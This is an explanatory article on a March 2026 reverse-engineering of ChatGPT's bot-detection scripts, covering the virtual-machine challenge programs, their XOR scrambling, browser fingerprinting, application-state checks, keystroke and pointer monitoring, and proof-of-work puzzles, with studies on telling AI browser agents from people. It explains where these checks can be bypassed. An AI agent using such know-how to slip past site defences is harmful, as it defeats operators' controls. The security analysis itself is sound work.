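# The March 2026 reverse-engineering analysis of ChatGPT's bot detection

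## How websites tell people from bots, and what was published in March 2026

On 29 March 2026 the security blog Buchodi's Threat Intel published an analysis of programs that run unseen in the browser when someone sends a message to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The programs are part of ChatGPT's defences against bots. A bot is a program that uses a website in place of a person, such as a script that opens ChatGPT every few seconds and submits the next question from a list. The blogger, who writes as Buchodi, attributed the main program to Turnstile, a bot test made by the internet company Cloudflare, but that attribution is open to doubt. The post also described a behaviour monitor and a computing puzzle under the name Sentinel, which ChatGPT's own code uses for its anti-abuse checks.

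### Why sites test their visitors

A request from a program can look exactly like a request from a person. This hardly matters for many sites, but it does where volume causes the harm, because one program can register thousands of accounts or try a long list of stolen passwords overnight. Programs can also scrape a site, which means collecting its content or output automatically and in bulk. For example, a shop's competitor might copy every price each night, or someone might put a million questions to a chatbot and store the answers. Bots also cost chatbot operators money, since every answer uses expensive computing hardware.

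Some bots identify themselves so that websites can let them in. OpenAI, for example, runs a cloud browser that visits other companies' sites on behalf of ChatGPT users, and it attaches a cryptographic signature to the browser's requests. A site can check the signature against a public key and admit the browser. This works only for bots whose operators want them to be recognized, so a site needs other evidence to tell whether any other visitor is a person or a bot.

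### Addresses, puzzles and silent tests

Every request on the internet comes from a numerical IP address, and an early way to stop a bot was to block its address or limit how many requests the site would accept from it. This assumes that each address belongs to one user. But bot operators can spread their requests over many addresses, and internet providers, which have run short of addresses, have many customers share each one. Giotsas and Fayed wrote in the Cloudflare study *One IP address, many users* (2025) that a single address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of people.

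In their measurements, Cloudflare's models labelled an average of 7% of the traffic from providers' shared addresses as automated, against 13.1% for other addresses, though the medians were almost equal. Site operators nevertheless limited the shared addresses three times more often. A real person whom the system treats as a bot is called a false positive. A typical case is a student who can't open a website because their phone shares an address with a stranger's misbehaving script. Address sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, so these errors affect people there more.

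The other approach was to give the visitor a task. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs; Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and two other computer scientists coined the name in 2003. Early versions asked people to type the letters in a distorted picture. *A Hybrid CAPTCHA Combining Generative AI with Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) describes how character-recognition software learned to read the letters, sites switched to picture puzzles, and neural networks then learned to classify the pictures. *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025) cites software that solved 100% of the image puzzles in version 2 of reCAPTCHA, Google's test. A bot operator without such software can use a CAPTCHA farm, which pays people to solve the puzzles.

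Meanwhile, real users kept solving CAPTCHAs, which took them an average of 32 seconds each, according to a Cloudflare figure reported in *Cloudflare releases alternative to CAPTCHAs* (Bushell-Embling, 2022). In the press release that launched Turnstile, Cloudflare (2022) estimated that people spent a total of 500 years on CAPTCHAs every day, or roughly half a billion puzzles at 32 seconds each.

Sites therefore moved towards tests that ask little or nothing of the visitor. The page includes a script in JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run, and the script examines the browser and how the visitor uses it. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) dates this change to work that Google introduced in 2013, and says such scripts observe mouse movements, timing and traces of the device, among other things. Some of these systems still show a puzzle, while others, such as version 3 of reCAPTCHA, only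 calculate a risk score in the background. According to *A Hybrid CAPTCHA*, the drawbacks of background scoring are that outsiders cannot see how the score is calculated and that the method involves monitoring people's behaviour across websites.

A silent test catches the simplest bots at once, because they fetch pages without a browser and never run the script. More capable bots use a headless browser, which is run by a program and has no visible window. Software companies use headless browsers to check that their own sites work, and a bot operator can run a hundred of them on one rented server. Because headless browsers run the script, the test has to look for subtler signs, such as a supposed desktop computer that reports no ordinary graphics card.

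Many of those signs can also go into a browser fingerprint, a set of readings about a device and browser that together can distinguish it from others. Many people have the same screen size or time zone, but far fewer have the same combination of screen size, time zone, graphics card, language setting and list of fonts. A site could therefore use largely the same readings to help detect a fake browser and to recognise a real person's browser on its next visit. Much of the privacy argument over silent tests starts from this overlap.

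The script also has a weakness that server-side filters don't, because it runs on the visitor's machine, where anyone, including people who write bots, can save and study it. Makers of such tests respond with obfuscation, which makes a program hard but not impossible to read. A programmer might rename a variable from "screenWidth" to "q7" and store every word of text as a row of numbers, without changing what the program does. Buchodi's analysis is a reading of an obfuscated script.

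In July 2026 Cloudflare introduced Precursor, a bot-detection system that analyses how a visitor behaves over a whole session, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber (*Cloudflare, yapay zekâ botlarına karşı yeni silahını tanıttı*, 2026).

### How a web app starts

ChatGPT's site is a web app, a website that works much like an installed program. It starts in stages, and the dispute over the March analysis depends on the order of those stages.

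1. The browser asks the server for the page and receives HTML, the text that sets out what the page contains. The browser draws it. The page may now look finished, while most of its controls still do nothing.
2. The browser downloads the page's JavaScript and runs it. ChatGPT's interface uses React, a popular JavaScript library for building interfaces.
3. The JavaScript takes over the HTML that the server sent and makes it interactive. It matches its own model of the page to what is already on the screen and attaches a function to each control, so that a click on the send button has an effect. Programmers call this step hydration.

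Once the app has started, the page holds new data called application state, such as a record of which conversation is open. A bot lacks this state if it only downloads the HTML, or if it sends back convincing readings about a screen and a graphics card without running ChatGPT's own code.

This is why Buchodi's post attracted more notice than another description of browser tests would have. According to a summary by Penligent, a security company, Buchodi decrypted 377 challenge programs, which are instructions the server sends to the browser to take readings and return a result. The readings covered the browser, Cloudflare's network and ChatGPT's React application state. The last kind checks whether this particular web app is running, which is more specific than checking whether the browser is real.

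### What Cloudflare documents about Turnstile

Cloudflare is a San Francisco company whose network stands between many websites and their visitors. It delivers pages from servers close to the visitor and filters out attacks. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turnstile* (2023) quotes the security specialist Troy Hunt, who put the company's share of internet traffic at about 20% and thought this made it better placed than anyone else to judge a request. He added that he did not know exactly what Cloudflare's Turnstile test did.

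Cloudflare released a public trial of Turnstile on 28 September 2022 and made it generally available, free of charge, a year later. Tatoris, Wolters and colleagues, in *Announcing Turnstile, a user-friendly, privacy-preserving alternative to CAPTCHA* (2022), argued for replacing CAPTCHA puzzles because people hated them and because the dominant supplier was an advertising company, to which small sites in effect handed their visitors' data. Cloudflare later reported that it had alternated between CAPTCHAs and its own test for over a year and found the two equally effective. Sites can use Turnstile without routing their traffic through Cloudflare.

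In its documentation, Cloudflare says that Turnstile runs a series of small JavaScript challenges in the background. Some require proof of work, a puzzle that takes the sender's computer some effort to solve but is easy for the server to check. One person won't notice the effort, but it adds up for someone who sends a million requests. Others require proof of space, which makes the sender commit memory or storage instead. Turnstile also probes for web APIs, the functions that a browser offers to pages, such as drawing graphics, and looks for the quirks of particular browsers and for signs of human behaviour. Tatoris and colleagues explained at the launch that machine-learning models compare the visitor with people who passed before. The results determine how hard a test the visitor gets.

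A site chooses one of three types of widget, the small box that Turnstile can place on a page. The recommended "managed" type shows a checkbox only to visitors whom Turnstile flags as risky. The non-interactive type displays the box but never requires a click. The invisible type shows nothing, so a visitor may pass or fail a test without knowing it took place.

Cloudflare's *Turnstile Privacy Addendum* (2025) gives examples of the data Turnstile uses: the IP address, the browser's description of itself, the site in question and the TLS fingerprint, a pattern in how a browser sets up an encrypted connection. Cloudflare states there that it uses this data to detect bots and improve that detection, not to identify or profile anyone. At Turnstile's launch, Tatoris and colleagues promised that it would never look for cookies such as a login cookie.

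By August 2026, the documentation also included a statement that Turnstile does not access, store or transmit users' communications, form entries or other page inputs. A copy of the same Cloudflare page from early April 2026, just after Buchodi's post, lacks that statement. No public evidence shows why Cloudflare added it, though the timing raises the possibility of a connection to the post. The statement covers what people type but does not mention application state.

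When the challenges succeed, Turnstile gives the browser a token, a string that the browser sends back as proof that it ran a check. On a login page, for example, the browser sends the token to the site's server along with the name and password. According to Cloudflare's *Validate the token*, the server forwards the token to Cloudflare with its own secret key, Cloudflare replies with success or failure, and the server accepts or rejects the login. A token lasts five minutes and is meant to be used only once. A used token may occasionally be accepted again because the record of its use takes time to spread across Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare aims to reject at least 99% of repeats that arrive five seconds or more after the first success.

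The site's server must check each token. Cloudflare warns site operators that an attacker can submit any string in place of a token, so a site that never checks has no protection, whatever its pages display. Some sites skip this step. In September 2026 Cloudflare released a tool to repair such incomplete installations, announcing it in *Agents can now set up your website's security with Turnstile Spin* (2026). A valid token shows only that some browser passed a test within the last five minutes, so the site can only infer whether a person was using it.

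*The most-seen UI on the Internet?* (Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore, 2026) reports that Turnstile and Cloudflare's full-page checks together appear 7.67 billion times a day, up from 2.14 billion in 2023. At that volume, even a low error rate would produce many wrong decisions. A hypothetical rate of one in a thousand would produce more than seven million a day.

### The post and its author

Buchodi's post of 29 March was titled *ChatGPT Won't Let You Type Until Cloudflare Reads Your React State*. A user named alberto-m submitted it the same day to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it got 139 points in about an hour. An OpenAI employee who signed as Nick soon joined the discussion and defended the checks, saying they protected against bots, scraping and fraud and kept scarce computing power for real users. Other participants complained that Cloudflare's tests kept stopping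 them because they used Firefox or a VPN, which hides a user's IP address.

Other blogs had covered the analysis by 30 March. *Cloudflare Reads Your React State Before You Can Type* (2026), on the personal site urandom.io, repeated the findings and called them uncomfortable. Buchodi edited the original post on 2 April. Wider press coverage followed a month later, when the Japanese news site Gigazine reported on the analysis on 2 May. Accounts that date the analysis to May 2026 are therefore wrong by more than a month.

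Little is public about Buchodi, who writes under a pseudonym. The publishing platform Ghost lists the blog under *Cybersecurity research, writeups, and threat analysis by buchodi*, with no biography. A later post dealt with advertising in ChatGPT. The mobile-security company NowSecure also credits "independent security researcher Buchodi" as guest author of *What the Transsion Telemetry Research Means for Mobile Security*. That research, which draws on data from June 2026, covers the usage reports that phones made by the Chinese manufacturer Transsion send back to the company. Buchodi again decrypted traffic that the manufacturer had concealed and listed its contents.

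## How the main program inspects the browser and the ChatGPT page

According to Buchodi, the server generates a new challenge program each time someone sends ChatGPT a message, and the resulting token accompanies the message.

### From the prepare request to the token

In Buchodi's account, the exchange has four steps:

1. The browser sends the server a request to prepare for a message.
2. The server returns a challenge program in scrambled form.
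3. Code in the page unscrambles the program and passes it to a virtual machine, which here means a small interpreter, written in JavaScript, that runs instructions in a private format. The instructions read values from the browser and from the page.
4. The program packs the results into a token, and the browser attaches the token to the request that carries the question.

ChatGPT's server receives the question together with evidence about the software that sent it, and it can withhold an answer if the token is missing or looks wrong. An analyst looking only at the browser can't see how the server weighs each reading. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) studied 10,000 websites in *Detecting Bot Detection* and warn that a site may look for a sign of automation and never act on what it finds.

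Most of this can happen before the user presses send. performance.dev's *Reverse Engineering ChatGPT Web* (2026), Dennis Brotzky's outside examination of the site, describes a "prepare" request and a "finalize" request that the page sends in the background before the visitor submits anything. When the visitor presses enter, the page makes one more quick call to confirm that the checks still hold, then sends the message. Someone who takes ten seconds to type a question would probably never notice the checks. Brotzky published in July and followed the requests of a logged-out visitor, so the sequence may differ from the one Buchodi saw in March.

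This order seems to conflict with the claim in the title of Buchodi's post that ChatGPT won't let people type until the check has read the app's state. A Hacker News user made the same point in a reply to MyNameIsNickT, the OpenAI employee who defended the checks. As the commenter understood it, the app loads, starts completely and only then sends its state. The commenter wrote that the post showed that a request follows the app's start, but not that the page blocks typing in the meantime.

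performance.dev also saw a Cloudflare challenge start as soon as the page loaded, and treated it as a separate system from OpenAI's Sentinel. OpenAI itself confirms that ChatGPT depends on Cloudflare's tests: OpenAI's *Network recommendations for ChatGPT errors on web and apps* includes Cloudflare's challenge domain in a list of domains that company networks should not block. But a site can run a Cloudflare test and a test of its own side by side, so this doesn't establish which of them Buchodi decrypted.

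### A private instruction format

Most scripts reach the browser as JavaScript text. Even after ordinary obfuscation, a patient reader can find where the text calls the browser's functions and work outwards from there. A virtual machine removes most of that text. *VirtSC* (2019), a paper on software protection, describes how a tool translates a program's instructions into a new, random instruction set and then creates an interpreter for that set alone. The user receives both the translated program and the interpreter. According to *XuanJia* (2026), which presents a tool of this type, software companies widely use this method to protect their code.

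The interpreter in ChatGPT's page handles 28 kinds of instruction. In a typical interpreter like this, each kind does one small job, such as copying a value, looking up an object's property or calling a function. The programs that Buchodi decrypted contained between 417 and 580 instructions each. They stored their working values in registers, which are numbered slots in the interpreter's memory, and the register addresses changed with every request.

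In plain JavaScript, a line that reads the width of the screen contains the words "screen" and "width". In a private format, the same step might be three numbers. In a made-up example, 7, 31 and 90 could mean "look up the property named in slot 31 and put the answer in slot 90". Someone reading the code has to study the interpreter to learn what instruction 7 does, then search the earlier instructions to find out what the program put in slot 31. On the next request, the same step might be 7, 64 and 12, so notes about slot 31 and searches for the old sequence would no longer help.

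As long as the 28 kinds of instruction keep their meanings, however, a reader can work out those meanings once and write a translator that follows values from slot to slot, whatever the slots' addresses. Buchodi presumably did something like this, since the 377 programs have at least 417 instructions each, or more than 157,000 in total.

Commercial obfuscation products can make analysis much harder. In *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis*, Kim, Lee and Cho (2026) applied VMProtect, a product that protects desktop software, to tiny test programs and recorded every executed instruction. A program of three instructions produced a record of 5,466 lines. They found 83 separate virtual machine operations in the record of another program, which only added two numbers. Their tool shortened the records by about 85%, but it took more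 than three minutes to process a program of 20 instructions and still left 2,461 lines.

These figures can't serve as an estimate for ChatGPT's programs, which need only a few hundred instructions. Their interpreter also runs in a browser, where the built-in developer tools let a reader pause a script and inspect its values. In both cases, though, the extra work comes from having to reconstruct an undocumented language before seeing what the program does.

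### The XOR layers

The server scrambles the program with an operation called XOR. Computers store numbers as bits, each of which is 0 or 1. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. With the made-up number 65 and the made-up key 42, it works like this:

| | In bits | As an ordinary number |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1000001 | 65 |
| Key | 0101010 | 42 |
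| Result of XOR | 1101011 | 107 |

Applying the same key again restores the original, because 107 XOR 42 = 65. In the standard code for text, 65 stands for "A" and 107 for "k", so anyone without the key sees "k" instead of "A". A reader who wrongly guessed that the key was 17 would get 122, or "z".

A sender can also apply several layers of scrambling. Scrambling 65 with the key 42 and then scrambling the result with the key 17 gives 122, and the recipient needs both keys to recover 65.

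No computer can break XOR encryption if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. But Buchodi found that the key to each layer travelled in the same exchange as the scrambled data, so someone who recorded their own browser's traffic had everything they needed to read the program.

The designers could do little to keep the keys from the user, because the browser needs them to unscramble and run the program, and the user controls the browser. Ordinary web encryption already hides the exchange from outsiders, such as a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi, so the XOR layers only hinder the person whose computer runs the program, including any bot operator.

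An alternative is to avoid sending a complete key. In a reply to MyNameIsNickT, a user called mike_hearn reported having developed the first version of Google's equivalent system. The user wrote that Google's program calculates a constantly changing key from the browser environment. Someone who ran such a program in an imperfect imitation of a browser would get the wrong key and unscramble only nonsense. A determined reader could still run the program in a real browser and see the correct key.

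### Readings of the browser and the device

Buchodi's three groups of readings, or layers, comprise 55 properties in all. The browser layer covers graphics, screen, hardware, fonts and storage.

Scripts usually collect graphics information through WebGL, the standard that lets web pages draw 3D images. WebGL can give a page the maker and model of the graphics hardware. Many rented servers draw images in software, so a bot running on one may report the name of a drawing program instead of a graphics card.

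Detecting fonts takes more effort because a page normally can't list the installed ones. A script adds text to the page where the user won't see it, sets it in a particular font and measures the space it takes up. If the computer lacks that font, the browser substitutes another, and the measurement usually changes. The script then removes the text and tries the next font.

A single value of this kind proves little, since a bot operator can copy a plausible screen size from any laptop. Keeping the whole set consistent is harder. For example, if a browser identifies itself as a phone browser but reports a 32-core processor and no touchscreen, at least one of those values is false. A false value doesn't always mean the visitor is a bot, because some people alter what their browser reports. A Firefox privacy setting, for instance, disguises or standardises the graphics, screen and font values.

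Buchodi's list of properties includes both facts about the device and browser functions that a script uses to obtain those facts. The table shows how each group typically divides between the two.

| Group | What a script can learn | What it uses to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics | Maker and model of the graphics hardware; limits on what it can draw | Functions that open a drawing area and query it |
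| Screen | Width, height and colour depth | Direct lookup |
| Hardware | Number of processor cores, approximate memory, touch support | Direct lookup |
| Fonts | Size of a test text, which hints at the installed fonts | Functions that add an element to the page, style it, measure it and remove it |
| Storage | How much space the site may use, and how much it has used | A function that estimates storage |

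The program therefore learns fewer than 55 facts about a user. Every modern browser has a function for adding an element to a page, so its name on the list reveals nothing about who is using the browser. Such functions can still help expose a bot, because a crude imitation of a browser may lack one of them or return something that no real browser would. A missing function could expose the imitation before the script had measured anything.

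Little in this layer is unusual. Gundelach and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites on a standard ranking between 27 February and 2 March 2026, four weeks before Buchodi's post. They wrapped the browser's functions in logging code before each page loaded, so they could see which properties the page's scripts looked up without decoding the scripts. They also planted decoy properties that exist only in browsers controlled by a program. A script that looked for a decoy was almost certainly testing for bots.

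Of the 7,944 sites that yielded data, 46% checked for at least one property whose only use is to detect automation. The team also examined the detection scripts on sites that blocked even automated browsers with a visible window. Cloudflare's scripts on those sites checked for an average of 13 decoys and covered all eight fingerprinting categories the team tracked, including graphics, fonts, audio and dimensions. Graphics, screen and font readings like those in Buchodi's list are therefore normal for Cloudflare's products, but they are too common elsewhere to identify who made a program.

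### Network location

The network readings include the visitor's IP address, city and region. The browser doesn't ask for permission to share them, because they don't come from the device's location sensor. Cloudflare estimates the location from the IP address, using a database it updates several times a week, according to Cloudflare's *IP geolocation*. A site owner can have Cloudflare attach the estimate to each web request as headers, which are labelled lines of information. Cloudflare's *Available Managed Transforms* lists headers for the visitor's city, country, continent, region, latitude and longitude.

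Cloudflare adds these headers between the browser and the site's server, so a program in the page can read their values only if the server copies them into the page. ChatGPT's server does this for at least one header, since performance.dev found the visitor's region in a block of initial data in the page. The challenge program is probably reading values that OpenAI's server put there.

If so, the server knew the user's location before the program ran, so the program can't be how OpenAI learns it. The readings make more sense as a consistency check. For example, if a bot operator loaded ChatGPT once in Frankfurt, saved the page's data and then sent messages from a hundred addresses in other countries, every token would contain the Frankfurt location, and the server could see that the messages were coming from somewhere else.

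A person in Lyon using a VPN server in Amsterdam would not cause such a mismatch, because the page load and the message would both appear to come from Amsterdam. The locations would differ only if the person switched the VPN on or off between the two. This assumes the server compares the locations, which an analysis of the browser's side can't establish.

In the thread under MyNameIsNickT's comment, one user described the network and application values as integrity checks that don't really identify anyone. This is truer of the application values than the network ones, since an IP address can be traced to a household.

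### Application state

Three names in Buchodi's list refer to data in ChatGPT's own web app:

- **The router context.** React Router is a library that decides which part of an app to show for each address within the site. React Router's documentation describes a component that hydrates, in the browser, a router that began on the server. The context is a record of settings and data that helps the browser continue where the server stopped.
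- **The loader data.** This is the information that the server gathered for the page. In ChatGPT's case, performance.dev found that it included decisions about what the app should fetch in advance, such as the list of models or the user's past conversations.
- **The client bootstrap.** This is ChatGPT's own block of starting data. It held the visitor's login status, language settings and region when performance.dev examined it, along with 556 switches that turn features on or off. The server works out the switches anew for each request.

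These names matter because some bots only imitate a browser. A real browser uses a lot of memory and processing power, so an operator who wants thousands of answers from ChatGPT may write a lighter program that pretends to be one. When a script looks up the screen width or the graphics card, the program returns a plausible value, such as 1920 or the name of a popular model. If the operator copied all the values from one real laptop, they will also be consistent with each other.

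The imitation can then run the challenge program and return plausible values for every device check. But it never loaded the ChatGPT page or started the app, so the program finds no router context. The resulting token describes a normal laptop on which ChatGPT isn't open.

A general browser test can't catch this because it has to work on any site, so it can't look for a particular app. One early commenter on Hacker News assumed that all sophisticated bot detectors ran similar app-specific checks. Such a check relies on names from one app's code, so whoever maintains the program must follow changes in ChatGPT's code closely. If OpenAI renamed its bootstrap data and nobody updated the check, real users' browsers would start to fail it.

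Commenters also disagreed about which bots the check would stop. Buchodi had written that a headless browser would lack the application state if it loaded the HTML without running the app's JavaScript. A Hacker News user called this meaningless because headless browsers run JavaScript as other browsers do. Another replied that people who scrape sites often turn JavaScript off to save time and computing power.

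The reply is correct about scraping, but Buchodi's example still fails. A browser with JavaScript off can't run the challenge program either, so it would have no token to send and would fail before the application-state check. A headless browser that loads ChatGPT and runs all its code has the same kind of application state as a person's browser, so only the other readings could expose it. The application-state check makes a difference for bots that run the challenge program but skip the app.

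Buchodi also made the stronger claim that the three properties exist only once the app has fully rendered and hydrated. Findings from performance.dev in July cast doubt on that. The router context and the bootstrap data were already in the page the server sent, and the loader data arrived in a stream alongside the HTML. A short script in the page creates the router context, so a browser could run that script and hold the context without ever downloading the main app.

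Finding the three names would then show that a client had received ChatGPT's page and begun to process it. To show that hydration had finished, the program would need more evidence, such as a value that the app changes as it starts. It may have such evidence, since OpenAI could have rearranged the page between March and July, or the program could look for the names in a part of the page's memory that stays empty until hydration. The distinction doesn't matter for the imitation browser that never loads the page, but a bot that loads the page and runs only some of its scripts might pass a check for the names alone.

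## The behaviour monitor and the computing puzzle

The main program's check for application state can't detect a headless browser that runs all of ChatGPT's code. Buchodi's post describes two more checks. One tracks how the visitor types and moves the pointer, and the other makes the visitor's computer solve a small puzzle.

### What Signal Orchestrator records

The behaviour monitor is called Signal Orchestrator. It has 271 instructions, while each of the main programs has at least 417. It has the browser report key presses, pointer movement, clicks, scrolling, pasting and mouse wheel movement, and it tracks 36 properties, such as keystroke timing and idle time. Any web page can receive these reports without asking permission, and many pages use them for ordinary purposes, such as saving a draft while someone types.

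The browser attaches a time to each event. Suppose someone types "hi", pressing H at 1,000 milliseconds, releasing it at 1,095 and pressing I at 1,180. The hold time for H is 95 milliseconds. The flight time, from releasing one key to pressing the next, is 85. A program can measure both without storing the letters.

Idle time is time when the visitor does nothing. People usually take longer to read a long answer than a short one before they ask the next question. A simple script might submit a question every five seconds, regardless of how long the answer is.

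A monitor misses anything that happens before it starts. In the thread under MyNameIsNickT's comment, mike_hearn gave this as a reason for a page to block typing until the script is ready, because if people could type earlier, a missing record would no longer suggest a bot. Others replied that the page could accept the typing and delay only the sending.

### Why timing can separate people from scripts

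Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, compared 56 students with seven AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate a browser. The students and the agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site that recorded their behaviour. Four of the agents typed with keystrokes at least some of the time:

| Agent | Average time between keys | Average hold time |
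|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | under 1 ms | under 1 ms |

The students' times were much longer and varied far more. The students also often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one. For comparison, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) treats about 180 milliseconds per key as typical of a person.

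The other three agents, including two from OpenAI, pasted their text. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac while using the Windows paste shortcut. A check that combined behaviour with browser readings could catch that contradiction.

Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise the students and each agent. On a scale where 1 means no errors, the classifier that used only browser readings scored 0.82, and the one that used only behaviour scored 0.999. The gap overstates how much behaviour helps tell people from bots, because many of the first classifier's errors were mistaking one agent for another. Still, Cloudflare's bot detection stopped only one of the seven agents.

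A bot's programmer can slow its typing. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), which also compared people, bots and agents, calls timing patterns unreliable because they are easy to alter. But a slower bot does not necessarily type like a person. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) tested this in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* for USB devices that pose as keyboards and type malicious commands. They kept the text of 18,816 recorded typing sessions and replaced the human timings with artificial ones. Their detectors used only hold and flight times.

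Independent random delays were easy to detect because a person's timing on one key is related to the timing on the keys before it. A single detector that the team trained on a mixture of imitation methods had the most trouble with two simple ones that preserved some of the structure of human timing. Given one human sample and one of these imitations, it would rate the imitation as more machine-like about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

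Detection improved quickly between 10 and 70 keystrokes, then levelled off. Many ChatGPT messages take fewer than 70 keystrokes. "Capital of Peru?" has 16 characters, so a monitor would have little typing to analyse unless it combined several messages or used other behaviour.

Pointer movement is one alternative. Choudhary and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a common automation tool. Three detectors limited to the labels "human" and "bot" classified 30% to 39% of the agent sessions as human. When the team added a third label, "agent", the detectors detected every agent session, even when the agent replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements.

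They had expected to detect agents by their pauses while the language model chose the next step. The signal instead came from Playwright, which doesn't produce the stream of small events that a physical mouse does. A click could land on a button without the pointer having moved towards it. A tool that produced those mouse events would remove the signal. The perfect score should also be treated with some caution, because the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent did other tasks such as filling in forms, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

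### Where timing misleads

Another user in the thread, toss1, objected to a different product, a keyboard app that analyses its owner's typing. They pointed out that typing with a bandaged finger or while holding an apple would change the pattern.

An older experiment supports the objection. In *One-handed Keystroke Biometric Identification Competition* (2015), Monaco, Perez and colleagues had 64 students type exam answers with both hands, then only the left, then only the right. Competing teams used some of the two-handed samples to identify who had typed the rest of the samples. The winning team identified the typist for 82.8% of the remaining two-handed samples, but only 30.5% of the left-handed and 40.2% of the right-handed ones.

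A bot check has an easier task, since it doesn't need to know which person is typing. People typing with one hand are usually slower and less regular, which makes them look even less like the agents in the table. Some illnesses have similar effects. *Discriminant Power of Smartphone-Derived Keystroke Dynamics for Mild Cognitive Impairment* found longer hold and flight times in people with mild cognitive impairment. *Day-to-day variability in naturalistic key-hold duration* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the typing of 73 people with Parkinson's. Each step from mild to medium to severe impact was associated with about 32% more day-to-day variation in hold time, while the average hold time showed no clear change.

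A detector that treated all unusual typing as suspicious would be more likely to flag these users than one that looked for very fast or very regular typing.

Assistive technology creates a more direct problem, because it can make a person's input look like a program's. AbilityNet's *Keyboard*, a guide to single-handed typing, recommends software that completes a word after its first few letters. It also suggests storing blocks of text that the user can insert with one word or keystroke. A monitor might then record one key press followed by a whole paragraph, much as it would if an agent had filled in the box. Dictation software can have the same effect.

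Pointer signals can mislead too. Many blind people operate websites with a keyboard, and pressing Enter on a button produces a click without any pointer movement, as does a tap on a phone. Pasting is also weak evidence of a bot on ChatGPT, where people often paste in a document and ask for a summary.

The recent studies don't show how often a detector would misjudge these users. Lotto and colleagues note that their data don't cover every accessibility tool and that they didn't measure false positives in real use. All the participants in the *FP-Agent* study were undergraduates at one university.

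### How the puzzle works

The other check is proof of work. The idea dates from attempts to stop email spam. Sending a message cost almost nothing, so researchers proposed making each sender use some computing time first. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a version that Back first proposed in 1997.

The puzzle relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a chosen result to a suitable text, so the sender has to guess.

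Suppose the server sends the text "blue42" and requires an addition that makes the last three digits of the hash 000. The user's computer tries "blue42-1", "blue42-2" and so on until it finds one that works, say "blue42-837", and sends back 837. This takes about 1,000 tries on average, but the server can check the answer by calculating one hash. Requiring four zeros would raise the average to about 10,000 tries without adding to the server's work.

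The time needed varies with luck. The chance of failing 1,000 times in a row is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Half of senders would finish within 693 tries, while one in 20 would need about 3,000 or more.

Back suggested that a server could raise the difficulty when it was busy and lower it afterwards. He also acknowledged that the method favours people with fast processors.

### What ChatGPT's puzzle costs a bot

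Buchodi reported that the puzzle data had 25 fields and that 72% of the puzzles took less than 5 milliseconds to solve. There were also seven yes-or-no flags, which were all zero in 100 samples. If the flags mark signs of automation, an ordinary browser should produce zeros. The samples therefore can't show what would change a flag to one, or whether ChatGPT still uses the flags.

The post gives the difficulty as 400,000 to 500,000 without saying what the number measures. It is unlikely to be the average number of tries, because 450,000 tries in 5 milliseconds would be 90 million a second, far more than a browser script can normally make. The number could instead be a limit that part of the hash must stay below, in which case a higher number would make the puzzle easier.

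Buchodi thought the puzzle added some cost but was not the main defence. At a solving time of 5 milliseconds each, a million puzzles take about 83 minutes of processor time, or just over eight minutes if split across ten cores. At a hypothetical but modest rental price of 5 cents an hour per core, solving them all would cost about 7 cents. A scraper also has to wait seconds for many of ChatGPT's answers, so a few more milliseconds per message would hardly slow it down.

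This calculation leaves out the slower 28% of puzzles, which the post doesn't describe. If those took longer only by chance, the 72% figure implies an average of about 4 milliseconds, with only 8% of puzzles taking more than 10. A million puzzles would then take about 65 minutes. The narrow range of difficulties fits this explanation, since it suggests that the server wasn't giving some visitors much harder puzzles.

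If the slower 28% took five seconds each, a million messages would need about 390 hours of processor time, or 16 days on one core. At the same made-up price, that would cost only about $20. Buchodi's view therefore holds even if the missing figures are far worse for bots than the published ones.

A Hacker News user heard their computer's fans run for about five seconds after pasting very long texts into ChatGPT, and asked whether the proof-of-work puzzle grew with the length of the message. Five seconds is 1,000 times as long as 5 milliseconds, and nothing in the published figures suggests such an increase. Others in the discussion complained that ChatGPT's page became slow in long chats, so the page itself may have been keeping the processor busy.

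Other systems set much harder puzzles. *NGCaptcha* (2025), which combines proof of work with a picture test, describes a puzzle that usually takes a browser one or two seconds, at least 200 times as long as most of ChatGPT's. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated that making spam unprofitable would take a puzzle lasting 43 seconds per email if spammers bought their own computers, and 346 seconds if they used a million hijacked ones. Using records from a large British internet provider, they then showed that puzzles this hard would also stop many legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email.

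ChatGPT would face the same conflict if it relied on the puzzle. Laurie and Clayton mention work that took 10 seconds on a fast desktop computer of the time and an hour or more on a handheld one. The gap between a rented server and a cheap phone may be smaller now, but a puzzle hard enough to hinder the server's operator would still delay the phone's owner more. The puzzle takes 5 milliseconds, so a phone 20 times slower would need only a tenth of a second.

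Like other silent tests, a puzzle that takes little computation stops the simplest scripts but does little against more sophisticated ones. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) notes that a bot can solve such puzzles in a full browser or pass them to another server. It cites the documentation of Anubis, a free proof-of-work tool for websites, which recommends combining the method with stronger ones such as fingerprinting.

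## OpenAI's case for the checks

MyNameIsNickT made the main public defence of the checks in two Hacker News comments on 29 March 2026, the day Buchodi's analysis appeared. He gave his name as Nick and said he worked on Integrity at OpenAI.

### The staff statement

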